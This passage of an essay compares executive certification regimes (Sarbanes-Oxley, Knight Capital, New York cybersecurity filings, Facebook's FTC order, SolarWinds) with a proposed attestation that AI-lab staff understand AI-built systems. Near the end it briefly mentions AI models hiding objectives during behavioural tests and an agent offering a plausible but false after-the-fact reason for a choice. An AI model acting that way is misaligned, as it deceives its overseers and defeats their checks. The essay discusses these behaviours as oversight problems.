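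Pozner and colleagues believe that companies under the stricter rules seemed respectable because the rules applied to them. Exempt companies lacked that advantage, so they had to show investors that they were serious, and dismissing the chief executive is a very visible way to do that. If the aim had been to repair the accounts, companies would have had more reason to dismiss the finance chief.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Among exempt companies, the "before" figure depends on one chief executive out of six. If the Act had changed nothing, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about one time in five. At the other companies, the raw share rose slightly, and the fall appears only after the statistical adjustments. These companies also did not have to comply with Section 404 until November 2004, more than halfway through the "after" period.

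The result disappeared when the researchers replaced the $75 million threshold with arbitrary ones at $60 million and $90 million, which supports the study's finding. But they also report that an earlier study of a broader set of companies found that the Act made boards more likely to replace chief executives after a restatement. The protection that Section 404 provides, if it exists, may be limited to small companies.

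An AI laboratory could gain the same kind of cover from an attestation that its staff understand its systems. After an accident, its leader could point to years of signed statements as proof of having taken the matter seriously, even if no one had done the work behind them.

### Prison for knowing and willful falsehood

The heaviest penalties are in Section 906, codified as Section 1350 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2022). A knowing false certification carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, and a willful one carries a fine of up to $5 million and up to twenty years.

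Both offenses require the officer to know that the report is false or otherwise fails to comply. Congress did not define "willfully", but in criminal law it usually means that the person also knew the conduct was unlawful. A finance chief who signed a report knowing that it overstated sales, but sincerely believing that the law allowed overstatement of that size, might be guilty only of the lesser offense. The distinction is narrow here because few people can sign a legal certificate they know to be false without suspecting that this is illegal.

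An officer who deliberately avoids the facts can still be criminally liable. At the trial of Bernard Ebbers, the former head of WorldCom, the judge told jurors that they could treat a conscious effort to avoid the truth as knowledge. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant suspected something, so an officer who was merely incurious has committed no crime under Section 906.

Section 906 also adds less than its penalties suggest, because the same Act created an offense of securities fraud that now carries up to 25 years in prison. A prosecutor who can prove that an officer took part in a fraud can bring that heavier charge. Without proof that the officer knew of the fraud, both charges will probably fail.

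Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive prosecuted under the Act. He founded HealthSouth, a national chain of rehabilitation clinics and hospitals based in Birmingham, Alabama, which had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. By the time of the verdict, fifteen former HealthSouth executives had pleaded guilty, and five former finance chiefs had testified against Scrushy, who blamed them for the fraud. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*.

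*Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) quotes one lawyer as saying that the "I didn't know" defense was "still alive and well". Another called Scrushy's acquittal a blow to the Act. But only one of the 36 counts concerned certification, and jurors who did not believe that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud could hardly convict him on that one. The trial took place in Birmingham, where Scrushy was a well-known benefactor, and John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, thought that a jury in a neutral city would have convicted him quickly.

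The case also offers some evidence that the Act worked on Scrushy's subordinates. According to CBS News, junior employees balked at continuing the fraud in mid-2002, as the new penalties put pressure on the people involved. Two of the finance chiefs who later testified, Weston Smith and William Owens, had pleaded guilty to certifying false reports. So the threat of prison may have helped expose the fraud even though it failed against Scrushy. In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower standard of proof in civil cases, ordered him to pay HealthSouth $2.88 billion in a suit that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf.

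### Repaying bonuses without personal fault

Under Section 304, by contrast, if misconduct causes a company to break the reporting rules and it has to restate its accounts, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus or share-based pay they received in the twelve months after the company first published the incorrect accounts. They must also repay any profit from selling its shares in that time.

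Until the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *U.S. SEC v. Jensen* in 2016, it was unclear whether the misconduct had to be the officers' own. The case concerned Basin Water, which made water treatment units. The SEC accused its former chief executive, Peter Jensen, and former finance chief, Thomas Tekulve, of inflating revenue. According to the SEC, some of the disputed sales were to entities that had bought the units with money borrowed from Basin and had no realistic prospect of repaying it. Basin restated its accounts for 2006 and 2007 after both men had left.

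A trial judge, without a jury, had cleared the officers of everything. The appeals court set that judgment aside because the SEC was entitled to a jury, and it also corrected the judge on two points of law. First, the SEC can make officers repay money under Section 304 even if the misconduct was someone else's, because, the court reasoned, officers should not profit from misconduct at the companies they are paid to run. Second, officers can break the SEC's certification rule by signing a false certification, not only by failing to sign one.

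On the second point, the court wrote that "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant". Officers need a sufficient basis for believing their certification is accurate. This is close to a duty to inquire, which Congress did not expressly put in the text officers sign.

The court did not decide how much an officer must have known to be liable for a false certification. Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose “Misconduct” Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement* explains that one of the three judges, Carlos Bea, would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. The court also did not define misconduct. The furniture maker's failure to replace a clerk might not qualify, but a sales manager's invention of orders almost certainly would.

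Suppose the sales manager did invent orders without the chief executive's knowledge. The chief executive received a $1.2 million bonus during the twelve months and made $800,000 by selling shares.

Repayment under Section 304: $1.2 million + $800,000 = $2 million

Since December 2023, stock exchange rules have also required listed companies to have a policy of recovering excess bonuses from executives after a restatement, even if nobody did anything wrong. If an executive was paid a $1.2 million bonus that would have been $900,000 on the correct figures, the company must recover $300,000. These rules cover more cases than Section 304 but recover less money in each.

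Requiring officers to repay money even when they were not at fault gives them a reason to care about errors they know nothing about, which the threat of prison does not. Such a rule also does not require proof of what anyone was thinking. A laboratory could make part of its leader's bonus repayable if outside examiners later found that a team could not explain a system covered by the attestation. But the leader would then have a financial interest in the examiners finding nothing, so someone else would have to choose the examiners.

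### Why courts want more than a signature

Investors who lose money can sue for fraud, but before the case can go ahead they have to describe facts that strongly suggest scienter, which means an intention to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness. Congress set this standard in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 to keep weak cases out of court.

After 2002, investors argued that an officer's signed certification was enough to show intent, because the officer either knew the report was false or had lied about having proper controls. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Garfield v. NDC Health Corporation* (2006), an investor and a county pension plan made this argument against a health information company, several of its officers and its auditor. The court held that the officers' certifications were not evidence of intent, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Compliance Hotline*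 (2006). It also held that "channel stuffing" (pushing extra goods onto customers to bring sales forward) is not necessarily fraud.

The Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, took the same view the following year. It reasoned that if a signature were enough, investors could show intent whenever a public company made an accounting error, and the 1995 law would mean nothing. According to Hamilton (2007), the court allowed for an exception when the officer had reason to suspect a misstatement because of "glaring accounting irregularities or other red flags". Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) cites both decisions as rejecting the idea that a certification alone is enough.

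The courts' reasoning seems sound, since all officers sign the same text and the signature cannot distinguish the honest ones from the others. In practice, lawyers need evidence of what the officers had been told. In a later case against Hanger, a maker of artificial limbs, investors relied mainly on a report by the company's own audit committee, which criticized the tone some of the defendants had set and described improper accounting. The Fifth Circuit revived part of that case after a lower court dismissed it.

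The SEC does not have to meet the requirements that the 1995 law sets for private investors, but it too has tended to bring false certification charges alongside other charges. Carter Ledyard's examples include a case about backdated stock options and one about executives who allegedly manipulated reserves to inflate income.

This rule also helps explain why candid companies fared worse. A published warning about weak sales controls is a red flag that the officers themselves signed. If the reported sales then turn out to be wrong, investors already have the fact they need to get past the first stage of a lawsuit. If the company had reported effective controls, investors would have to find an internal memo or a former employee willing to talk.

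### Whether to punish recklessness

An officer who ignores an obvious danger is reckless. Suppose internal auditors send the furniture maker's chief executive a memo titled "No one is matching invoices", and the chief executive signs the certification without opening it. The chief executive does not know that sales are overstated, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove that the executive deliberately avoided finding out. The executive could therefore escape conviction under Section 906.

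*Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2003), a law review comment, argued that Congress should close this gap by replacing the two overlapping certifications with one and making recklessness a crime. Executives can find out what is happening in their company far more cheaply than investors can, so those who don't try should face the threat of punishment. The comment predicted more accurate reports, lower total costs of obtaining information and more confident investors.

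The usual reply is that prosecutors and juries judge recklessness with hindsight. Large companies produce thousands of warnings a year, most of them minor, but after a restatement the one that mattered looks obvious. Officers who feared prison for missing such a warning might discourage staff from putting concerns in writing, and able people might refuse the job at the troubled companies that need them most.

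I find the first half of this reply stronger than the second. Rice and colleagues' results suggest that written admissions already get companies into trouble, and criminal liability for recklessness would make the consequences more serious. The fear of losing able officers is harder to assess because Congress has never made reckless certification a crime under Section 906, so nobody has been able to measure the effect. But companies could still find chief executives after Congress introduced the present penalties.

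A rough calculation shows how much punishment it would take to make candor pay. Suppose a company has found a weakness, and reporting it would cost $2 million in dearer borrowing. There is a 20% chance that the company will later have to restate. If it does, having warned will cost it an extra $1 million in lawsuits. To make warning the cheaper choice, the expected penalty for silence after a restatement must exceed:

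$2 million ÷ 20% + $1 million = $11 million

If regulators can prove concealment in only one case in ten, the penalty has to be over $110 million. A much smaller penalty would be enough if regulators caught more cases, or if reporting the weakness led the company to fix it, making a restatement less likely. Lawmakers could also lower the required penalty by reducing the cost of warning, for example by stopping plaintiffs from using a timely warning as evidence of intent. That would protect some officers who knew about a problem and did nothing, so the protection should probably end if they failed to fix the weakness within a set time.

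I would punish leaders who knowingly sign a false statement that their staff understand an AI-built system, make leaders repay bonuses if they didn't know the statement was false, and protect prompt admissions that a team does not understand its system. Criminal liability for recklessness makes less sense while nobody agrees on what "understand" means, because a leader could not tell which warnings a jury would later consider obvious.

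### Telling an empty certification from a sound one

Because the certification's wording is fixed, a reader has to look elsewhere for signs that it means something. The reader learns little even from a company's own report that its controls are effective. Suppose that out of 1,000 companies, 100 report weak controls and 25 will have to restate their accounts. If 30% of those 25 reported weak controls, about 7 gave a warning and the other 18 reported effective controls.

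Restatement rate after an admission of weakness: 7 ÷ 100 = 7%

Restatement rate after a clean report: 18 ÷ 900 = 2%

The overall restatement rate is 2.5%, so a clean report barely changes what an investor should expect. An admission changes it more, although 93 of the 100 companies that made one would not restate. The figure of 100 is assumed, but any realistic number would give a similar result.

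Several other signs are more useful, though some are visible only to directors, auditors or regulators.

| What to look at | Suggests an empty certification | Suggests a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| When weaknesses appear | Only in amended reports or with a restatement | In the original report, before anyone finds an error |
| Who finds them | New managers, soon after replacing the people who signed | The people who signed the earlier reports |
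| Money | Every report is clean while the company is raising funds | The company has admitted a flaw when that was expensive |
| Auditor | Earns large fees from the company for other services | Earns little beyond the audit |
| Choice of tests | Nobody can explain why staff tested these controls | Staff can trace each test to a large error it guards against |
| What the signer saw | A stack of signatures with no exceptions | Test results, including failures, and what happened next |

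The first four rows rest mainly on Rice and Weber's predictors, which describe tendencies in a sample of companies that had all restated. A company with good controls may have nothing to admit, and a new chief executive may exaggerate old problems to make later results look better. The fifth row draws on Aobdia and colleagues' findings about auditors. The last row follows from the Basin Water decision that a signer needs a sufficient basis. I would check that row first, because an officer who has never seen a failed test has probably seen only summaries.

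An attestation about staff understanding would be harder to check in this way, because it has no equivalent of a restatement. A company whose accounts are wrong will often run out of cash or fail to collect money it has recorded as sales, but a laboratory may carry on for years without having to admit that its engineers don't understand their training code. Someone would have to look for the problem, for instance by re-examining a few teams without notice some months after the leader signed, or by asking after every serious incident whether the responsible staff had been able to explain the system before it happened. The laboratory would also need to keep the original test results, so that investigators could compare what the leader had been told with what the leader signed.

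## What happened when executives certified software and security systems

Regulators have extended signed certifications from company accounts to trading software, computer security and privacy. In these cases, as at an AI laboratory, the person who signs usually can't read the code and relies on specialists, who may not have read all of it.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

A broker whose computers connect directly to a stock exchange can send it a huge number of mistaken orders before anyone notices. In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, to make brokers control this risk. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed the firm's own financial limits. They must keep a written description of these controls and review them regularly. The chief executive must certify each year that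 the controls comply with the rule.

Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's trouble began with Power Peg, an old function in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

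In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the program's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On August 1, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million on the unwanted positions, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

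Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and no automatic control enforced it. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too. This suggests they didn't understand that the old code was the cause.

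Knight's chief executive had signed the yearly certification in March. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, which the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed sub-certifications in a report with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight complied.

The SEC found the certification defective because a firm can have processes without having controls that comply. But better wording would probably not have prevented the loss. The chief executive thought he was certifying compliance, so he would presumably have signed a correctly worded statement too, even though it would have been false.

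The reviews behind the signature were a more serious problem. Compliance staff had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. Employees disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. When the chief executive signed, the description of Knight's controls still left out key systems, and he knew that staff were revising it.

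In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight changed that system but did not broadly consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software. This was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The order was against the company, not its chief executive. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight lost in the accident, so the certification rule gave Knight little additional reason to be careful.

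WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to check the wording of their own certifications. Almost any company can truthfully say that it has processes, so an attestation that staff understand AI-built systems would need to name the process and give its result.

### New York's choice between certifying and confessing

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and mortgage lenders in the state. Since its cybersecurity regulation took effect in 2017, these companies have had to file a signed statement about their compliance every year. At first, the form only let them certify that they complied. A company that had found serious gaps had to document them for inspectors but did not have to list them in the filing.

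The New York Department of Financial Services' *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) added an alternative to certifying compliance. By April 15 each year, a company must either certify that it materially complied during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. An acknowledgment must list every section the company did not materially comply with, describe the nature and extent of the failure, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it has been fixed. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign.

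The regulation doesn't limit this certification to what the signer knows. The company must have enough data and documents to determine accurately that it complied and to show this to others. It doesn't have to file this evidence, as Paul Hastings points out, but must keep it for five years. A company that certifies without the evidence breaks the rule even if its systems turn out to be secure.

*N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.4* requires a company's board, or equivalent body, to have "sufficient understanding" of cybersecurity to oversee it. A chief executive who certifies material compliance with the whole regulation is therefore also vouching for the directors' understanding. The requirement is not very demanding, because directors may use advisers and the section does not require them to take a test. Companies must also verify that their key security staff take steps to keep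 their knowledge current, and those steps are easier to check than the knowledge itself.

The regulator has penalized at least one company over a false certification. In March 2020, state examiners began a routine review of Residential Mortgage Services, a lender based in Maine. The company filed its certification for 2019 during the examination, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The examiners found that it had never fully investigated an intruder's access to an employee's email. When the regulator prompted the company to investigate, it discovered that the intruder had reached customers' data. The certification was also inaccurate because the company had not done the comprehensive risk assessment the regulation required (Arnold & Porter, 2021). The company paid $1.5 million, according to Crowell's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* (2021).

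Other penalties have followed:

- Eight car insurers paid $19 million between them after intruders took driver's license numbers through their online quotation tools, according to *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*.
- Healthplex paid $2 million over a breach in 2021 and had to hire an independent auditor to examine its login controls, the National Law Review reported.
- Two Delta Dental companies paid $2.25 million over poor procedures for responding to incidents, according to Insurance Journal's *Delta Dental Insurers to Pay New York $2.25M Over Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).
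- Order Express paid $250,000 in August 2026, according to MLex's *Order Express agrees to pay New York DFS $250,000 over cybersecurity deficiencies* (2026).

On November 19, 2026, the regulator announced penalties of $4.75 million for Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company, and $2 million for Rocket Mortgage, which had bought it. Rocket had failed to report six break-ins to employees' email accounts between December 2019 and August 2021, according to *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026). The regulator learned of them only when examiners visited in October 2021.

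In three of the six break-ins, a software migration had left the accounts without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In the other three, the authentication worked, but employees approved the intruder's login request. An executive could have truthfully certified that those accounts had the required control, and the intruder would still have got in because of how employees used it.

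Rocket paid its penalty five years after the examiners' visit, and an executive who signed a certification could easily have left by then. The Rocket, Healthplex and Residential Mortgage cases also concern events from before companies had the option to acknowledge failures, so we can't tell from them whether that option makes companies more candid. The rule on acknowledgments does not guarantee leniency, and a company that uses one gives its regulator a signed list of its own violations. But the company does not have to publish the list, so it may have less to fear from investors and lenders than a company that reports a material weakness.

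The regulator also requires companies to keep their evidence current by updating their risk assessments every year and whenever a change in their business or technology materially alters the risk. In September 2026, the regulator said the launch of powerful new AI models can make an update necessary, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

### Mark Zuckerberg's privacy certifications

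The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook in 2019 of breaking an earlier privacy order, partly by misleading users about who could see their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC put the terms into force, although two commissioners dissented.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Facebook's chief executive and designated compliance officers to certify every quarter that the company has a privacy program that complies with the order in all material respects. They must also certify that the company knows of no material failure that it has not corrected or disclosed. A yearly certification covers the whole order. The order names Mark Zuckerberg as the signer for as long as he runs the company.

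The order limits what the chief executive has to look at, although James Kohm, an FTC official, told WGBH (2019), "There's no way that the CEO can bury his head in the sand." Under the text that the FTC (2019) filed in court, the chief executive relies "solely" on his personal knowledge, sub-certifications from knowledgeable staff, and certain internal documents. For the quarterly certification, these documents are summaries of the company's privacy reviews and any material issues in its incident reports. He also receives the full reviews of risky products, but the certification does not depend on his reading them.

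This list specifies how much evidence a signer needs, which the Sarbanes-Oxley certification leaves open. It protects the chief executive from the accusation that he should have looked elsewhere, and staff can see from it which documents have to be accurate. But if staff leave a problem out of the summaries and sub-certifications, he can sign honestly without ever learning of it.

The order also requires checks beyond his signature. Before it launches or changes a product, Facebook must review the privacy risks and record its decision. An independent assessor approved by the FTC examines the privacy program every two years. The assessor must identify the evidence behind each finding and explain why it is sufficient, and no finding may rest primarily on what management asserts or attests. Facebook can't remove the assessor without the approval of a committee of independent directors, which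 meets the assessor each quarter, partly without management present.

Facebook must also keep documents that "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance, as well as the supporting evidence that companies normally collect for a certification. An investigator who suspects that a certification is false needs the evidence against it.

The FTC said that a false certification would expose Zuckerberg and the compliance officers to individual civil and criminal penalties, although he signs in his official capacity on Facebook's behalf. In May 2023, the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the order, and said that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. It proposed tighter restrictions on the company but no penalties for Zuckerberg. The public evidence of problems came from the assessor and the FTC, not from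 the certifications.

### SolarWinds and the limits of accounting controls

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. News emerged in December 2020 that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which customers then installed. In 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated the company's defenses. Brown had given sub-certifications to the senior managers responsible for certifying the company's reports to investors, and the SEC alleged that the sub-certifications were false, according to JD Supra's *SEC v. SolarWinds*.

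The SEC also tried to apply accounting law to computer security. A 1977 amendment to the securities laws requires public companies to have internal accounting controls, including controls over access to their assets. The SEC argued that source code and databases were among SolarWinds' most vital assets, so weak protection for them was a failure of accounting controls. It used the same theory in a June 2024 settlement with R.R. Donnelley, a communications and marketing company (Steptoe & Johnson, *New York Federal Court Refuses to Extend Accounting Controls Requirements*). No federal court had ruled on the theory before the SolarWinds case (Debevoise, *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case*, 2024).

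On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the theory. The judge held that accounting controls exist to make a company's financial information accurate and complete, and that the term cannot reasonably cover a company's "password and VPN protocols" (ruling quoted in Mondaq). *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, 2024) reports that the judge also rejected the claim that SolarWinds' disclosure controls had failed.

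The claims over Brown's sub-certifications also failed. The judge had already decided that the company's warnings to investors about cyberattacks were adequate, given what it knew at the time. The claims that the sub-certifications had contributed to misleading reports were therefore "logically unsustainable", according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds Fall*. Signing a sub-certification carelessly is still risky, because these claims would have been harder to dismiss if the reports had been misleading.

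The judge did let the SEC pursue fraud claims over a statement on SolarWinds' website that described its password rules and access controls. The statement was specific enough to compare with the company's internal records, whereas the warnings to investors described what might happen. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent.

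Other courts don't have to follow this one trial judge's decision, but it is a reason not to assume that Sarbanes-Oxley already covers an AI laboratory's technical systems. Someone who wants a leader to vouch for what staff understand will need a rule or contract that clearly covers it.

### Certifying accounts that an AI system produced

When a finance department lets an AI model draft accounting entries, the ordinary Section 302 certification also becomes partly a statement about software. Sampath (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the Number* that officers used to have a "reasonable basis" for signing because each person in a chain could explain their judgment. A model leaves a gap in that chain. The consulting firm WTW described a similar gap in March 2026.

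The certification refers to the officer's knowledge and does not use the words "reasonable basis". But the phrase is close to the "sufficient basis" that the Ninth Circuit required in the Basin Water case, so an officer would be unwise to dismiss the consultant's argument.

Sampath describes a client whose software approved payments automatically. Every payment satisfied the system's rules, but the underlying data were wrong, so the client overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others. The furniture maker could make the same mistake if it automatically approved bills below $5,000. Suppose a supplier charges $1,400 for varnish and the AI enters the amount as $4,100. The approval control works as designed and approves the payment because it is below the limit, but the company overpays by $2,700. To catch the error, the company also has to compare the entry with the supplier's bill.

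Sampath emphasizes that a model can't testify or defend a figure as a company's controller can. That matters less for the varnish entry than for some others, because the bill shows what the company owes and a clerk can correct the figure without knowing how the model produced it. An officer could have a sound basis for certifying thousands of such entries if staff had checked a good sample against the original documents.

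An estimate is harder to check than a bill. If an AI model estimates that 3% of customers will fail to pay, no document can confirm the figure when the officer signs. The model's explanation may be persuasive without reflecting how it reached the figure, so the officer needs someone who knows the customers well enough to say why 3% is more reasonable than 6%. Much of an AI laboratory's training code is similarly hard to check, because staff often have no independent record of what the right result would be.

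Sampath reports that many finance departments assume the technology department is responsible for the AI. Technology staff can keep a model running, but they usually don't know how large an accounting error must be to matter. When an auditor asks who monitors the model for declining performance, finance may refer them to the technology department, which refers them to the supplier. Sampath recommends that finance set the limits and that the company record every automated decision, specify what a reviewer must see and keep, and test both the model and the human review. The PCAOB has said in public remarks that AI should support professional judgment, not replace it, and that companies should document how they produce and review its output.

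Sampath advises large companies on finance projects for a living, and so may be inclined to see a need for more of them. The advice on records is still sensible, because an officer who is challenged two years later will need to show what people checked at the time.

### What made a technical certification checkable

| What the certification covers | Who signs | What they state | Who examines it | What happened |
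|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' trading controls (Knight) | Chief executive, yearly | The controls comply with the market access rule; Knight's statement mentioned only "processes" | Knight's own staff, and the SEC after the accident | Loss of over $460 million; $12 million fine for the company |
| Cybersecurity in New York | Top executive and security chief, yearly | The company materially complied, or a list of its failures | State examiners, who can ask for five years of records | Penalties for companies, sometimes years later |
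| Facebook's privacy program | Chief executive and compliance officers, quarterly and yearly | The program complies, and the company knows of no material failure it has not corrected or disclosed | An independent assessor and the FTC | FTC alleged failures in 2023; no penalty for Zuckerberg |
| SolarWinds' security | Security officer, for senior managers | A sub-certification supporting the company's reports to investors | The SEC, after the breach | Judge dismissed claims over the sub-certifications |
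| Accounts with AI-produced entries | Chief executive and finance chief, quarterly | The usual Section 302 text | The company's staff and outside auditors | Advisers are debating what basis an officer needs |

Statements about specific facts were the easiest to check. New York requires multi-factor authentication for almost everyone who uses a company's systems, so an examiner can pick an account and see whether logging in requires a second proof of identity. But the market access rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and people can disagree about whether controls meet that standard until there is a failure. Knight's staff concluded that its controls met the standard, and the SEC found a year after the accident that they had not.

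A precise statement is of little use if nobody checks it, and a regulator that waits for a disaster will learn about only the worst failures. New York's examiners found the problems at Residential Mortgage Services and Rocket by visiting and looking through records. Facebook's assessor checks on a regular schedule and is not allowed to rely on management's word alone.

New York's acknowledgment form also makes a failure easier to check, because the company uses it to say where the problem is and when it promises to finish repairs. Examiners can return on that date. If a company can only certify compliance, examiners first have to find the problem themselves.

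The drawback of more precise requirements is that an examiner can confirm a control is present without learning whether it works. The Rocket employees who approved an intruder's login were using a control that an examiner could have marked as present. Attendance records for a course on a laboratory's training code would be just as easy to check, and an examiner would learn as little from them about whether staff understand the code.

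Knight's accident suggests a better kind of check. In July 2012, an examiner could have asked Knight's engineers what the reused flag would do on a server that still had the old code, then tried the flag on a test server and compared the result with their answers. The examiner might not have thought to ask about that flag, but could reasonably have started with settings the engineers had just changed and old code they had never removed.

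## Defining and testing whether staff understand a system

An examiner could have checked what Knight's engineers said about the reused flag by switching it on, much as an auditor checks sales against shipping records. A signed statement that staff understand a training system is much harder to prove wrong. If a laboratory's leader signs one and an engineer then can't answer a question about the system, the leader can reply that the question was too hard, that a colleague knows the answer, or that nobody needs to know it. There is no accepted standard for deciding whether the leader is right.

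The European Union's AI Act uses similar words, expecting the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to "correctly interpret" their output. As Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, the Act does not define how accurate the interpretation must be or how to check it.

For an attestation that staff understand a system, the closest equivalent to a financial restatement would be an accident, but an accident is poor evidence of whether the attestation was true. Teams that know their systems well also have accidents. After an accident, engineers study the code to find the cause, so by the time an investigator interviews them, they may understand it far better than they did when the leader signed.

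Staff also cannot fully understand an AI model, because nobody can fully explain what the billions of numbers that determine its behavior do. Engineers write the program that trains the model, but training sets those numbers. Researchers have made some progress. Seth and Sankarapu cite tests of a model's internal activity that caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but they conclude that such methods are not mature enough to verify that a model has no hidden objectives. A leader who attested that staff fully understand a model would be signing a false statement, so the attestation has to specify what they understand.

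### What an examiner can reasonably ask

Suppose AI agents at a laboratory have rewritten the program that removes duplicate documents from its training data. Four engineers directed the work and accepted the result. An examiner could ask them about the code, the reasons behind it, the experiments or the trained model.

| What there is to understand | A question for the engineers | Can they reasonably be expected to answer? |
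|---|---|---|
| Code and design | What does the program do with two documents that differ only in their date? | Yes, in detail |
| Reasons for choices | Why does it count documents as duplicates when 80% of their words match? | Yes, in detail |
| Experimental results | How do you know that the new program improves the trained model? | Yes, including any anomalies |
| The model's internal workings | Why did the model get better at arithmetic but worse at French? | Only as far as anyone in the field could |

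Someone can understand one of these without the others. An engineer might know exactly how the 80% rule works but not why it is 80%, because an agent chose the number and nobody asked why. If asked afterwards, the agent may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. The engineer could still give a good reason for using 80% if they had tried 70% and 90% and compared the results.

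Bodkin and colleagues' proposal for comprehension audits divides the subject in much the same way and sets a required depth for each part. The people responsible must deeply understand the design, the software's behavior and the process that produced it, including the main tradeoffs. They need good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results. They need only a limited understanding of the model's internal workings, and don't have to explain the root causes of its behavior or know more about deep learning than the rest of the industry does.

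This limit makes the examination fair, but it also means that staff could pass without knowing whether their model has a hidden objective. Testing the model's behavior does not resolve this, because a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same results as a model that has none. Whoever signs an attestation based on these tiers would need to disclose that it does not establish whether the model has a hidden objective.

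*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that whether someone understands enough depends on who they are, what they need to understand and why. It also distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI system generates its output. The four engineers could know everything they need to about removing duplicates without being able to explain how the agents came up with the program.

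### Whose understanding counts

Few people could answer every question about a large piece of AI research, so Bodkin and colleagues require that for each important aspect, at least one of the people responsible can answer questions about it adequately. Different people may cover different aspects, and nobody has to say in advance who covers what.

This is realistic, but it could leave a serious gap undetected. Suppose one engineer knows that the program discards documents without a date, and another knows that the laboratory's medical texts have no dates. Both can answer questions about their own part, but neither has realized that the program is discarding all the medical texts.

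*Understanding-First AI Engineering* defines collective understanding by four conditions. The members' knowledge must be complementary, they must be able to find and combine the relevant expertise, they must be able to examine disagreements, and the group must be able to maintain this ability as people leave and evidence changes. A well-stocked document library is not enough by itself, because someone has to be able to find the right document and use it. An examiner could test for collective understanding by asking questions that no single engineer can answer and watching whether the group works them out.

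Departures are a particular problem when only one person understands part of a system. Bodkin and colleagues would let staff keep building on a former employee's work only if they show within a set period that they understand it. They suggest two months for important systems. That seems long for a laboratory whose agents can rewrite a system in a week, although a shorter period might stop work whenever an expert resigned.

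### How much understanding is enough

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a minimum that they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least a person in a particular job must understand for their oversight of an AI system to be more than a formality. A person above the threshold can do three things:

- **Verify:** find errors and contradictions in the AI's output, even when it reads well. One of the four engineers might notice that the program's reported number of deletions is impossible.
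- **Reconstruct:** work out the reasoning behind the output under time pressure, without the AI's summary. If the next model suddenly performs badly on medical questions, the engineer can trace how the program might have caused it.
- **Recognize limits:** notice when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop or call for help. The engineer refuses to run the program on a language that nobody has tested.

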